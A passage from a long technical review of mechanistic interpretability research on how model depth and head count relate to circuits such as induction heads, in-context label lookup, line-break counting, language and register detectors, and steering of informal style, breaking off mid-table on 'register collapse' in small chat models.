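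There is fairly direct evidence that adding heads helps a model learn a circuit. Baherwani and colleagues trained one-layer models on a task in which each output is the parity of three particular bits out of 16. Adding heads consistently reduced the loss. They suggest that each head has a separate chance of learning a useful attention pattern, so with more heads, at least one is more likely to succeed. Even a model with 128 one-dimensional heads could learn the task. On a different task, where the model must first infer a hidden rule from the sequence, models with heads this small learned more slowly, probably because the heads couldn't carry enough information about the rule.

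The analysis in *Leaner Transformers* (2025) shows that using more heads makes an attention layer easier to optimize, which is another reason why heads may help. In the paper's experiments, models with more heads often needed fewer layers. But in the simplified model of *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026), redundant heads add lasting noise to the output unless the attention mechanism suppresses it.

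Extra layers have more mixed effects. In the hidden-rule task, one layer wasn't enough, and each increase in depth improved the results. In the parity task, a one-layer model learned reliably, but models with eight or 12 layers failed to solve it within 10,000 steps. Models had trouble learning where to attend, and when the researchers pushed a model's attention towards the right places, it learned almost at once. The 12-layer model that failed at multiplication is another case where more layers and heads didn't solve the problem.

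In *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that size helped a model learn more rules but did not set a hard limit. Each number in their sequences is the remainder when a weighted sum of the previous two is divided by 127. The weights are the hidden rule, which the model must infer from the sequence. When the training data mixed all the rules from the start, a two-layer model could learn two of them. A deeper or wider model could learn three, but none they tested learned four. The two-layer model did learn four when they introduced the rules one at a time.

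If a small model can represent a circuit but is unlikely to form it, then more random seeds, more relevant data or a better training order should sometimes produce it.

Still, training a larger model may be the cheaper way to get the circuit. In the invented example, a laboratory would need 45 runs of the 100M model for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, but only one run of the 1.6B model. If the cost of a run is proportional to the number of parameters, the 45 small runs would cost nearly three times as much as the large one.

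## The same circuits in published models of different sizes

If small models often have the capacity for circuits that they fail to form, the circuits of large published models should often appear in smaller ones, at least in a weaker form. The Pythia models were the natural ones to check first because they share training data.

### Similar components at similar times

Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, tested Pythia models on four simple tasks at points throughout training. One was the task about John and Mary. In the others, the model had to choose a pronoun that fit a name, a verb that agreed with its subject, or a war's end year that was later than its start year. They measured performance in models with up to 12 billion parameters and searched for circuits in those with 70 million to 2.8 billion.

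Most models learned each task after training on about the same number of tokens. Induction heads usually appeared soon after 2 billion tokens. Name-mover heads, which copy the recipient's name in the last step of the John and Mary task, appeared after 2 to 8 billion. Above a certain size, extra parameters didn't speed up learning, and on the John and Mary task the 6.9B and 12B models learned about as slowly as the 160M model. By the end of training, all but the 70M model performed about equally well.

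Models from 160M to 2.8B parameters also solved the John and Mary task in a similar way. Induction heads detect the repeated name, a second group of heads uses this information to steer the name-mover heads away from that name, and the name-mover heads copy the other one. Individual heads changed function during training. In the 160M model, one name-mover head stopped copying names after about 30 billion tokens, but the overall method stayed the same.

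The 70M model never learned this task, though it may have enough layers. It has six, and the 160M model's circuit is a chain of four heads, including the previous-token head that an induction head relies on. However, other computations may occupy the layers that the chain would need.

Circuits got bigger in bigger models. For each task, Tigges and colleagues looked for the smallest set of connections that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance. The number of heads and MLPs in these circuits correlated with model size, with coefficients from 0.6 to 0.9. But Pythia has only six sizes in this range, and with six points a correlation has to exceed about 0.81 to pass the usual significance test. Only the correlation for the task about years does. Bigger models may also use bigger circuits than the task requires.

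Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, compared nine training runs at each of four Pythia sizes, from 14M to 410M. He measured how much attention each head gives to the previous token, the first half of the induction circuit. Strong previous-token heads emerged at every size, including the smallest, after roughly 2 billion tokens. In larger models they began to form slightly earlier, developed faster and reached a higher peak. The layer in which they formed varied between runs. Trott measured only where the heads attend, so they may still differ in how much they contribute to predictions.

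### Fewer heads in a larger model

Pythia-1B has fewer layers and heads than the smaller Pythia-410M, so it should be worse at induction if either number limits that ability at this scale.

In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu (2026) counted the induction heads in these two models and in two from the Allen Institute for AI, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters but uses about 1 billion for each token. Xu gave the models 2,000 sequences of random tokens in which the last token had occurred once before, and recorded how often they predicted the token that had followed it the first time. A head counted as an induction head if it gave that token at least 50 times as much attention as it would if it attended to all tokens evenly. Xu then ablated all of these heads together.

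| Model | Heads in all | Induction heads | Share of heads | Accuracy | Accuracy after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 384 | 11 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 0.0% |
| Pythia-1B | 128 | 3 | 2.3% | 4.05% | 0.25% |
| OLMo 1B | 256 | 3 | 1.2% | 1.00% | 0.05% |
| OLMoE | 256 | 4 | 1.6% | 4.80% | 0.00% |

The 1B Pythia model has a third as many heads and two thirds as many layers as the 410M model, but it did about as well. Its heads are four times as large, which may make up for having fewer of them. All the accuracies are low, so the comparison is based on 81 correct answers against 74.

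The ablations show that a handful of heads can account for most of a model's induction ability. Xu concludes that a small, fixed circuit of 3 to 11 heads carries induction in models of very different sizes, but the table doesn't support the word "fixed". The count falls from 11 in Pythia 410M to 3 in Pythia 1B, nearly in proportion to the total number of heads. It also depends heavily on the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff from 50 to 30 gives the 1B model 6 induction heads, and lowering it to 10 gives it 11, the same number the 410M model has at a cutoff of 50. Four models are too few to establish a fixed number or a fixed share.

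Xu also claims that 17 to 19 per cent of heads do identifiable specialized work across an eightfold range of sizes. The models behind this figure span a 3.3-fold range, from 124M to 410M parameters. Including the paper's 51M model would make the range eightfold, but the figure doesn't cover that model. Much of the agreement between models also comes from the method. Xu ranked the heads in each model by how specialized they seemed and examined only the top 30 of 144 or the top 80 of 384. Both are 20.8 per cent of the total, so the result could not have been higher than that. A different method gave about 18 per cent for two Pythia models, but between 5 and 27 per cent for the three models in the 1B class.

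### A circuit that learns labels from examples

Labelling text by kind is closer to what a register circuit would have to do than induction, which copies a token after an exact match. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) traces how models learn to label text from examples. Its prompts list short sentences, each followed by an invented label, such as "foo" after pleasant remarks and "bar" after complaints, and end with a new sentence for the model to label. Because the labels are arbitrary, the model can learn what they stand for only from the prompt.

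In Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers of 32 heads, the circuit has these main parts:

| Part | Where | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Writers, about 20 heads | Layers 10–23 | Copy the class of each sentence to the label after it |
| Query heads, mainly two | Layers 22–23 | Write the class of the new sentence at the end of the prompt |
| Readers, about 90 heads | Upper layers | Attend to labels with a matching class and copy them |
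| Copiers | Last six layers | Turn much of what the readers collect into scores for the next token |
| Brakes, 24 heads | Layers 22–34 | Lower the score of the most recent label |

A reader works like an induction head that matches classes instead of tokens. The key is the class stored at a label, and the value is the label. To check this, the researchers measured the margin, or the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the other label, in nats. When they swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, the effect on the margin passed through the readers' values. When they replaced a sentence with one of the other class but kept its label, the effect passed through the keys.

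The brakes correct a bias. The readers prefer recent labels, and without the brakes the model favours whichever label came last.

The circuit also has a switch. Attention weights have to add up to one, so a reader that finds nothing useful must still attend to something, and these readers fall back on the first token of the prompt. Sixteen heads in the early layers detect whether any label has occurred before. Later heads collect this information into a signal at the end of the prompt, which Gao and Gao call the gate. It lowers the score that readers give to the first token. The share of a reader's attention that goes to matching labels is

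m = n·e^L / (n·e^L + (N − n) + r + e^S)

Here n of the N labels match, L is their score relative to the labels that don't match, S is the score of the first token, and r is the contribution of all other tokens. If two of four labels match, L is 2, S is 4 and r is negligible, the matching labels get 21 per cent of the attention. In one of the readers, the gate lowered the first token's score by 3.25 relative to the matching labels, which would raise their share to 78 per cent in this example. The formula describes prompts of a given length well but overestimates the attention on matching labels in longer ones.

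The researchers found the same main stages in Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers of 24 heads, and SmolLM3-3B, which has 36 layers of 16. SmolLM3 has as many layers as Qwen3-4B but half as many heads, yet both had a margin of about 5.4 nats when the labels were ordinary words that described the classes. The two models were also trained differently, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of heads, but having half as many evidently didn't prevent the circuit from forming.

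### What one head can write

No single reader matters much in Qwen3-4B. Removing the most important one lowers the margin by 0.09 nats, while removing 20 together lowers it by 0.74. Gao and Gao explain this with a limit on what one head can add directly to the margin:

contribution ≤ m × ‖WΔv‖ × ‖w‖ / ρ

The first factor, m, is now the head's attention to the relevant labels. WΔv is the difference between the vectors the head writes for the two labels, w is the direction in the residual stream that favours the correct label, and ρ is the overall scale of the final residual stream. A head can't contribute much if it attends weakly, writes similar vectors for both labels, or adds to a stream that is already large.

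No head in Qwen3-4B had a measured contribution of more than 0.2 nats, so a margin of 1.3 nats would need at least seven heads. Changing the class of the new sentence moves the margin by about 1.3 nats. That requires at least four heads, because one head's contribution can change by at most 0.4 nats, from +0.2 to −0.2. In practice, 14 heads account for half of the change and 46 for 80 per cent.

The 0.2 nats was measured in one trained model, so it doesn't show that the task requires many heads. Another model's heads could write more strongly, and the right label beats the wrong one whenever the margin is above zero. When the researchers trained a tiny transformer on a synthetic version of the task, it reached a margin of about 10 nats with one or two readers.

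Weak output doesn't fully explain the number of readers in Qwen3-4B either. If it did, amplifying a few readers should make up for removing the rest. Removing 17 of the 20 readers worsened performance by 0.89 nats with one set of labels. Multiplying the output of the other three by four recovered only about half of that, and multiplying it by eight made performance worse. The 17 heads apparently carry information that the other three lack.

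### Four sizes of Qwen3

Gao and Gao then looked for the circuit in base models of four sizes, none of which had been instruction-tuned. They also used labels with meanings of their own. In half of these prompts, "animal" labelled sentences about animals and "food" labelled sentences about food, and in the other half they swapped the two words. Wei and colleagues had earlier found that when labels are swapped, large models follow the examples while small ones go by what the words mean.

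Half the sum of the two margins measures how strongly the model follows the examples, and half the difference measures how strongly it follows the words' meaning. For the 8B model, these values are (6.74 + 1.05)/2 = 3.90 and (6.74 − 1.05)/2 = 2.85. To count readers and brakes, the researchers removed each head in roughly the upper half of the model and checked whether the margin fell or rose. The numbers of heads per layer are calculated from the number of heads tested.

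| | 0.6B | 1.7B | 4B | 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 28 | 28 | 36 | 36 |
| Heads per layer | 16 | 16 | 32 | 32 |
| Margin, invented labels | 0.32 | 0.87 | 1.62 | 2.43 |
| Margin, fitting words | 2.18 | 3.30 | 5.40 | 6.74 |
| Margin, exchanged words | −0.03 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 1.05 |
| Part that follows the examples | 1.07 | 1.72 | 2.87 | 3.90 |
| Part that follows word meaning | 1.10 | 1.58 | 2.52 | 2.85 |
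| Readers | 70 | 48 | 89 | 103 |
| Sum of the readers' effects | −2.08 | −2.60 | −4.69 | −5.94 |
| Brakes | 13 | 13 | 56 | 32 |
| Sum of the brakes' effects | +0.82 | +1.21 | +3.76 | +3.27 |

Every model size has readers, brakes and a working gate, although at 4B adding the gate signal had a clear effect only at double strength. The counts are rough because the researchers counted a head whenever a 95 per cent interval for its effect excluded zero. Even if no head had any effect, about seven of the 288 heads tested in each small model would look like brakes by chance.

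The 0.6B and 1.7B models have the same number of layers and heads, and so do the 4B and 8B models, but the larger model in each pair is wider. With exchanged words, the margin rises by 1.08 nats from the smallest model to the largest. Differences within the two pairs account for 0.87 of that, which the number of layers or heads can't explain. The step from 1.7B to 4B, where layers and heads both increase, adds only 0.21. With invented labels, about two thirds of the improvement occurs within the pairs.

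A test that records only the winning label would place a threshold around 1.7B, since the 0.6B model's margin is just below zero and the 1.7B model's is too close to zero to tell which label wins. No new component appears at that size. The influence of the examples and the influence of word meaning both grow with model size, but the first grows faster and overtakes the second. Gao and Gao suggest that other abilities that seem to appear at a certain size may also come from shifts in the strength of existing parts.

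Training can change these strengths without any change in architecture. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-4B has the same number of layers and heads and the same width as the base model, but the part of its margin that follows the examples is 7.30 nats instead of 2.87. This increase is bigger than the one from the 0.6B to the 8B base model. In the tuned model, the heads identified in the base model still carried 79 per cent of that part of the margin.

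Oddly, the parts also sit in the same places in both models of each pair. The 4B and 8B models share their five strongest readers and their five strongest brakes, down to each head's number within its layer. Those numbers are arbitrary, and Xu found that six runs of a 51M model that differed only in their random seed used different heads for the same task. Gao and Gao can't tell whether the match comes from the starting weights, the order of the data or the task. Until someone explains the match, the two models in a pair shouldn't count as fully independent evidence.

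### Models without readers or without a gate

The 1B OLMo-2 model seems never to develop readers. Gao and Gao tested saved versions of it and the 7B model on prompts in which every label appears only once. The 7B model preferred the correct label after 630 billion tokens of training, but the 1B model still preferred the wrong one after 4 trillion. The 1B model could already copy repeated labels in the first version tested, and it later learned to withhold a label when none had repeated.

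The researchers inferred the absence of readers from the model's answers to 30 prompts per version and didn't search for the heads, so the apparent size threshold is uncertain. Size alone also can't explain the result, because Qwen3-0.6B has readers, while Pythia-1.4B, with more than twice as many parameters, answered at chance level throughout training. The two models have similar layouts, with 28 layers of 16 heads in Qwen3-0.6B and 24 layers of 16 in Pythia-1.4B. The researchers tested Qwen3-0.6B on prompts with more examples, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that training matters more here than the number of layers or heads.

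To test the effect of training data directly, they built the circuit themselves. They first set the weights of a three-layer attention-only model by hand, and the model reproduced the lookup and the gate. Its input includes the class of each sentence, which a real language model has to compute from the words.

They then trained a model with four layers, eight heads per layer, and 3.4 million parameters from scratch. Each "sentence" in the training data was three words that shared exactly one of eight hidden classes, and the labels changed with every prompt. Labels repeated in half of the prompts in one version of the data and in all of the prompts in another. All six runs learned the task and formed the parts that store and read the labels, but none formed a gate. The trained models answered equally well whether or not a label had repeated.

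In these data, looking up a label always gave the right answer, so a gate would have been useless. A third version therefore made the correct answer unpredictable whenever no label had repeated, so that looking up a label helped only after a repetition. Four of five runs learned the task, and all four formed a gate. Their margins were about 9 nats when labels repeated and about 2 when they didn't.

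To test whether the signal controls behaviour, the researchers pushed it towards "repeated" or "not repeated". In one run, pushing it towards "not repeated" cut the margin from 9.1 to 0.7 nats, while a random change of the same size lowered it only to 7.0. Pushing the signal had a clear effect in at least one direction in three of the four runs. It had almost no effect in the runs without a gate.

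The architecture was the same in all of these runs, so the data decided whether the gate formed.

### Choosing "an" before "accountant"

The evidence for a real threshold is stronger in a task that requires a model to look ahead. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the model should produce "an" before "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, tested Qwen3 models on sentences like this. The 0.6B and 1.7B models always predicted "a", which is more common in English. The 4B and 8B models sometimes correctly predicted "an", and the 14B model did so more than 80 per cent of the time.

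To see what the models were doing, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that approximate the output of a model's MLPs using a small number of active features. Many of these features have a recognizable meaning. In the 14B model, a feature for "accountant" is already active at the word "is". It activates other features that raise the probability of "an".

Models that performed poorly had such features too. When the 4B and 8B models wrongly chose "a", multiplying the activation of the features for the planned word by five greatly increased the probability of "an", while amplifying random features did not help. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers kept the model's other features fixed, so the planned word's features work largely through intermediate ones. The 4B and 8B models therefore have the later part of the circuit, but they don't activate the earlier part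 strongly or often enough. When these models failed, far fewer features for the planned word were active than when they succeeded, and the smallest models seldom had any active.

The threshold in performance is real, and it isn't caused by an inability to work out the next noun. In a similar task, smaller models calculated that one dog was left but still wrote "there are 1 dog". The 14B model has more layers, more heads and greater width than the 8B model, so comparing the two can't show which of these matters. But the number of layers and heads can't explain the improvement from 4B to 8B, and the success of amplification means the 8B model doesn't need extra layers to turn a planned noun into the right article.

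Hanna and Ameisen suspect that competition for capacity leads small models to learn only the kinds of planning that help most. This would fit their results on completing rhyming couplets. Even the 14B model usually picked up the rhyme only near the end of the second line, and the researchers found little evidence that it shaped the line to lead up to a chosen word.

### Counting to the end of a line

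The best case for needing several heads comes from predicting line breaks in text with a fixed line width, a task that requires precision. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) traces how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. The model counts the characters in the current line, compares the count with the width of earlier lines, and checks whether the next word will fit.

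Several heads produce the count together. Each of the main counting heads in the first layer outputs a vector that moves roughly along a straight line as the count grows, and the sum of their outputs follows a curve that keeps neighbouring counts apart. The combined output of five heads in the first layer predicts the count with an R² of 0.93 (where 1 is perfect), and 11 heads in the first two layers reach 0.97.

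The comparison with the line width also takes several heads. One of them gives nearly the same output when 5 characters remain as when 17 do. Two others respond most strongly to changes in different ranges, so the three together can distinguish all the distances. A head can only average its inputs and apply a linear transformation, so it can't bend a straight representation into a curve. Without an MLP, a finer count therefore takes more heads.

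This limits how precisely a model can count, so one with fewer heads should count less exactly rather than fail outright. Gurnee and colleagues note that even tiny models can predict line breaks if they have enough context.

T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) repeats the test on open models, with 1,000 documents wrapped at 150 characters.

| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Line breaks predicted correctly |
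|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 48 | 25 | 19.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 12 | 36.1% |
| Pythia-410M | 24 | 16 | 63.8% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 28 | 16 | 39.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28 | 16 | at least 60.7% |

GPT-2 XL has twice as many layers as Pythia-410M and three times as many heads in all, but it is far worse at the task. T-Tech attributes the difference mainly to the models' training data, which may have contained different amounts of text with fixed line widths. Within Qwen3, the big improvement is between two models with the same number of layers and heads.

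The smaller of the two Pythia models seems to count as well as the larger one, so the jump between them may not be an effect of the extra layers and heads. A linear readout of the smaller model's activations predicts the position in the line with an R² of 0.74, against 0.72 for the larger model. The 160M model probably falls short later, when it has to compare the count with the line width and the length of the next word. Only an intervention could confirm this, because a readout can find information that the model doesn't use.

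### How much of its depth a circuit uses

The same readouts show that a deeper model doesn't necessarily use its extra layers for extra steps. The position in the line is easiest to read at layer 3 of 12 in Pythia-160M and at layer 6 of 24 in Pythia-410M. The larger model takes twice as many layers to get there, but its count is no more accurate. In Qwen3-8B, which has 36 layers, the position is easiest to read at layer 5.

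An induction circuit also needs only two layers, far fewer than the 16 in Pythia-1B or the 24 in Pythia-410M. The three induction heads that Xu found in Pythia-1B are in layers 4 and 7, counting from zero, and the strongest ones in Pythia-410M are in the first half of the model.

But at least some of the remaining layers also contribute, through heads whose effects are too small to notice separately but can add up. In Qwen3-4B, Gao and Gao removed each of the 640 heads in the first 20 layers, one at a time, at the end of the prompt. For 636 of them, the margin changed by less than 0.02 nats. When they removed all the heads in these layers that they hadn't assigned to the circuit together, the margin fell by about 0.2 to 0.4 nats, depending on the labels.

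Spreading a step over several layers can also make it work better. In SmolLM3, the researchers strengthened the class information stored at the labels, using prompts on which the model couldn't do the task unaided. Adding the full amount at one layer raised the margin by 0.37 nats, while dividing the same amount among four layers raised it by 0.56. When they doubled the amount, the gain from one layer fell to 0.20, but the gain from four rose to 0.69. They think each layer uses and changes what the previous one added. If so, a shallower model could have the same circuit as a deeper one but with a weaker signal passing through it.

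## How language models tell text registers apart

No published study seems to have tested how changing a model's number of layers or heads affects the circuits it uses to tell registers apart. The evidence comes from models that were already trained and from related problems. Researchers have traced how a six-layer model uses a signal that the text is in German, looked for neurons that mark patents or emails in models of seven sizes, and changed a larger model's activations to make it write more casually.

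### A circuit for German phrases

The closest thing to a worked-out circuit is in Pythia-70M. In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) studied a fourth-layer MLP neuron that is active throughout German text. Researchers call this a context neuron.

To find this neuron, they recorded 10,000 activations of every neuron on German text and 10,000 on English text, and looked for the threshold that best separated the two. They scored each neuron with F1, which combines precision (the share of text marked as German that is German) with recall (the share of German text that is marked). This neuron scored 0.97 out of a possible 1.

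The neuron affects predictions in two ways. Its output directly raises the scores of frequent German tokens and hardly changes those of frequent English ones. It also switches on neurons in later MLPs that complete common German phrases. For example, if "Damen", "und" and "Herren" were single tokens, a later neuron could respond to "Damen und" by raising the probability of "Herren", but only while the German neuron is active. Quirke and colleagues call this a contextual n-gram circuit, where an n-gram is a sequence of n tokens.

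Researchers ablated the German neuron by fixing it at its average activation on English text, which raised the model's loss on German by more than 10 per cent. To measure the neuron's direct effect, they ablated it but gave every later component its activation from a normal run, so that only the neuron's own contribution to the output was missing. To measure the indirect effect, they left the neuron alone and gave the later components their activations from the ablated run. On 189 three-token phrases, ablation more than doubled the loss, and the increase came through the later components. The researchers had chosen these phrases because they showed this effect, so the figure doesn't describe German phrases in general.

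Both parts of the circuit formed early in training, at about the tenth saved version of the model, but they weren't yet connected. The model could already complete the phrases, and ablating the German neuron made almost no difference. By version 13 the neuron separated German from English with an F1 of 0.9, but the model still barely used it at version 20, when ablating it raised the loss on German text by only 0.4 per cent. The effect grew gradually to over 10 per cent at version 100.

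Oddly, the model completed the phrases about as well before the parts were connected as after. Quirke and colleagues suspect, but haven't tested, that the connection reduces interference. A small model has to store many phrases in few neurons, so unrelated text can partly activate the wrong neurons. A German signal could keep the German phrases from activating in English text.

Neurons that detect a language but have little effect seem to be common. At some point in training, 229 neurons in this small model detected German with an F1 score of at least 0.85. Most lost this ability soon afterwards, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect. A high detection score is therefore poor evidence that a model uses the signal.

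### How far the German case carries over

The German neuron doesn't show that six layers are enough to detect a register. German and English share few words, so a single token is often enough to identify the language, which is seldom true of register.

The later half of the circuit should carry over better. The phrase neurons depend on how active the context neuron is, and the same arrangement would work if that neuron marked legal prose. The direct route is simpler still, because a neuron for legal prose could raise the scores of "hereby" and "pursuant" without a later layer.

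In one respect, a model may even learn to use a text's register more easily than its language. "Damen und" is recognizably German without earlier context, which may be why the model could complete such phrases without the German neuron. In the example about returning the deposit, the last few words are the same in both texts, so a model needs information from earlier in the text to choose the right continuation. Connecting a register detector to the prediction would lower the loss in such cases, and the overall reduction would depend on how often they occur.

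Quirke and colleagues didn't trace how the German neuron gets its information. "Die" is a word in both German and English, so on such tokens attention heads must supply evidence from earlier in the text. The neuron is in the fourth layer, and Pythia's MLPs can use the output of heads only from earlier layers, so these heads must be in the first three layers.

### Context neurons at seven sizes

Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, had already found context neurons in Pythia models from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They searched for neurons that mark one of nine European languages, nine programming languages or nine sources of text. The categories closest to registers are the sources of text, which include court opinions, patents, company emails, Wikipedia and the forum Hacker News.

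For each passage, the researchers averaged every neuron's activation over all the tokens, then trained probes that could use only one or a few neurons. Averaging can make a neuron look more sensitive to context than it is. A neuron active only on the word "plaintiff" would have a higher average on court opinions but carry no signal at any other word. So they also recorded activations token by token. One neuron in the 1B model is active on the keyword "return" in Go code but not in other programming languages that use it. Because the token is the same, the neuron must be responding to what came before.

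Setting such a neuron to zero raises the loss on the matching kind of text and barely affects other kinds, so the models do use these signals. Removing one neuron raised the loss on French by an average of 8 per cent in the 70M model but by only 0.2 per cent in the 6.9B model, which has about 43 times as many neurons. The larger model can hardly be worse at detecting French, so it probably spreads the detection over more neurons, as Griffiths and Musolesi found for semantic roles.

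The score of the best single neuron for a feature follows no single pattern as models grow. Scores for parts of speech and compound words were similar at every size. Some kinds of context had a neuron that detected them well only in the larger models, and other features seemed to gain or lose such a neuron almost at random. Scores can also fall with size. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of text in capital letters. A small model might have one neuron for all such text, while a large model might have separate neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and shouting on the internet. Each of these would be worse at detecting capitals in general.

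A smaller model may spread the same information across several neurons that a larger model holds in one dedicated context neuron. If such a neuron appears only above a certain size, that doesn't by itself establish the threshold on which the argument from size depends. Averaged over all the models and features, the best single neuron had an F1 of 0.83, and probes with eight neurons reached about 0.90.

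### Register, topic and vocabulary

A neuron that distinguishes patents from other text could be responding to numbered claims or mentions of semiconductors rather than to register. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their language labels. The passages with those labels all come from parliamentary proceedings and are similar in style and topic, so a probe that seems to detect a language might be detecting style or topic instead.

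Labels by source can also hide a real register signal. Suppose a neuron is active on all academic prose and on nothing else. Two of the nine sources are academic, one made up of research papers in physics, mathematics and similar fields and the other of medical abstracts, and all nine are about equally common in the test. As a detector of the research papers, the neuron has perfect recall, but half of what it marks is medical, so its precision is 0.5:

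F1 = 2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 0.67

A neuron that responded to physics and mathematics vocabulary could easily score higher than a perfect register neuron, in which case the search would select the topic neuron.

Experimenters can reduce the confusion by holding something constant, but each choice leaves other differences in place.

| Comparison | Held constant | Can still differ |
|---|---|---|
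| Court opinions and emails | Mostly the language | Register, topic, vocabulary, layout |
| One word used as slang and literally | The word | Register, meaning, topic, mood |
| One statement in formal and plain wording | Most of the content | Register, vocabulary, length |

### Context features in a one-layer model

Single neurons are often poor detectors of a text register. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, so it would be a poor detector of any one of them.

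They use a small calculation to explain why training produces such mixtures. Suppose four kinds of text are equally common, each calls for a different next token, and the model has a single neuron that is either on or off. If the neuron is on for just one kind, the model predicts that kind's token with certainty but has to guess among three tokens the rest of the time, so its average loss is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.82 nats. If the neuron is on for two kinds, the model always guesses between two tokens, and its loss is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Because the mixed neuron gives better predictions, a small model can end up without a neuron specifically for legal prose.

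To separate the mixtures, researchers use a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that learns to rebuild the model's activations from a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + …

Here x is the vector of activations, b is a constant, each d is a fixed direction, and each f is the strength of one feature. Training penalizes both the error in rebuilding x and the total strength of the features, so most of them stay at zero. The researchers choose the number of features, and choosing more tends to split broad features into narrower ones.

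Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a transformer with one attention layer and one MLP of 512 neurons. They tried lists of 512 to 131,072 features and looked most closely at one with 4,096. The features included ones for Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. In one run, over a hundred features responded to the word "the" in different contexts.

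A model does not always need several layers to detect what kind of text it is reading. The features for scripts are weak evidence for this, because an Arabic letter is visible in the token itself, and much the same is true of DNA and base64. The features for "the" are stronger evidence, because the token never changes, so the only attention layer must have supplied the difference. This fits the earlier calculation that one head can weigh a list of cues.

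A one-layer model can also use such a signal directly, because the MLP's output goes straight into the prediction. It can't contain the German circuit that Quirke and colleagues found, because in that circuit a neuron in one MLP controls neurons in later MLPs. It might do something similar if attention heads brought both the evidence for German and the previous words to the same neuron. Nobody has shown how well a one-layer model would do this for register.

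### The same word as slang and as plain English

In "That movie was straight fire", the last word is slang, while "a big fire in London" is literal. Kialy, Shtarkberg and Klein (2026), in *A Universal Vibe*, collected about 8,600 uses of words like this in English, Hebrew and Russian, and examined how the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B represents them. The model has 42 layers. They used sparse autoencoders with 131,072 features on the residual stream at layers 9 and 20, and read the features at the position of the word itself. Each feature received the score

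Δ = share of slang uses where it is active − share of literal uses where it is active

For each language, the researchers listed the 100 features with the highest scores. Nine features were on all three lists at layer 9, and ten were at layer 20. This overlap is unlikely to be due to chance, because when the researchers shuffled the labels "slang" and "literal" 10,000 times, the average overlap was 0.74 features and the largest was 7. Most of the listed features belonged to only one language, and none detected slang well on its own. When one feature was active, the token was slang 97 per cent of the time, but the feature was active on only 24 per cent of the slang tokens.

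The design only partly controls for vocabulary, because the score pools all the words of a language. Suppose the English data had only two words with 100 uses each, and "fire" was slang in 80 of its uses but "wet" in only 20. A feature that responded to every "fire" would be active in 80 per cent of the slang uses and 20 per cent of the literal ones, so it would score 0.6 without detecting slang. Shuffling the labels doesn't rule out such word detection, since it also breaks the link between each word and its usual sense. The overlap between languages makes word detection a less likely explanation for the shared features, but "fire" is among the chosen words in both English and Hebrew.

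Another problem is that some features may track enthusiasm, because slang such as "fire" expresses praise. Kialy and colleagues accept that register and meaning don't separate cleanly, and describe the features as strongly associated with informal register rather than a pure signal for it.

The researchers' steering experiment doesn't depend on the scores being clean. They averaged the directions of the ten shared features at layer 20 and added the result to the residual stream at each token the model generated, with strengths from −150 to 100. GPT-4o-mini then rated the formality of the text from 0 to 1. Formality fell as the strength rose in all nine languages, including six that weren't used to find the features. In those six, which include Japanese, Georgian and Amharic, average formality fell from 0.55 to 0.25. Random directions had no comparable effect. Given the prompt "In my opinion,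 the movie was...", the model produced measured prose at one extreme and local slang at the other, including a Russian word that literally means "bomb".

The correlation between strength and formality was negative everywhere, but it ranged only from −0.33 to −0.51, so a straight line explains only about 11 to 26 per cent of the variation in formality. The automatic ratings also agreed only moderately with human ones (a correlation of 0.62 in the four languages where the researchers checked).

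This is the best evidence so far that a model has a signal for informal register and that its later layers can turn the signal into informal wording. It is weaker evidence that the model normally does this, because the signal was added from outside. Ablating the features while the model reads a chat would test whether its casual continuations depend on them.

The study's results can't show whether heads or MLPs produce the signal, because the residual stream holds the sum of their outputs. But two uses of the same word start from the same token vector. To the extent that the features separate these uses, heads must have carried information from the earlier words, perhaps with MLPs processing it before or afterwards.

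The shared features were already present at layer 9, less than a quarter of the way through the model. Steering at layer 9 worked slightly better than at layer 20 in the three source languages. Kialy and colleagues didn't look for the earliest layer where these features appear, and they leave open whether smaller models have them.

### Three models, three voices

Small chat models tend to fall into a narrow way of talking when asked about themselves. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, call this register collapse. They gave three models introspective prompts, such as "What's a question that fascinates you?", and practical ones, such as a request for a tomato soup recipe. For each model, they identified nouns that were common in the introspective answers and rare in the practical ones. Then they found the feature most closely tied to the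 introspective answers and subtracted or added its direction in the residual stream.

| Model | How it talks about itself | Introspective answers with these nouns | After suppressing one feature | Practical answers with these nouns after amplifying it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | Philosophy of mind | 93% | 9% | 53–73% |
| Gemma 2 2B | Disclaimers, comparisons with humans | 100% | 17% | Text breaks down first |
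| Llama 3.1 8B | Encyclopedic, about AI's abilities | 97% | 40% | 50–80% |

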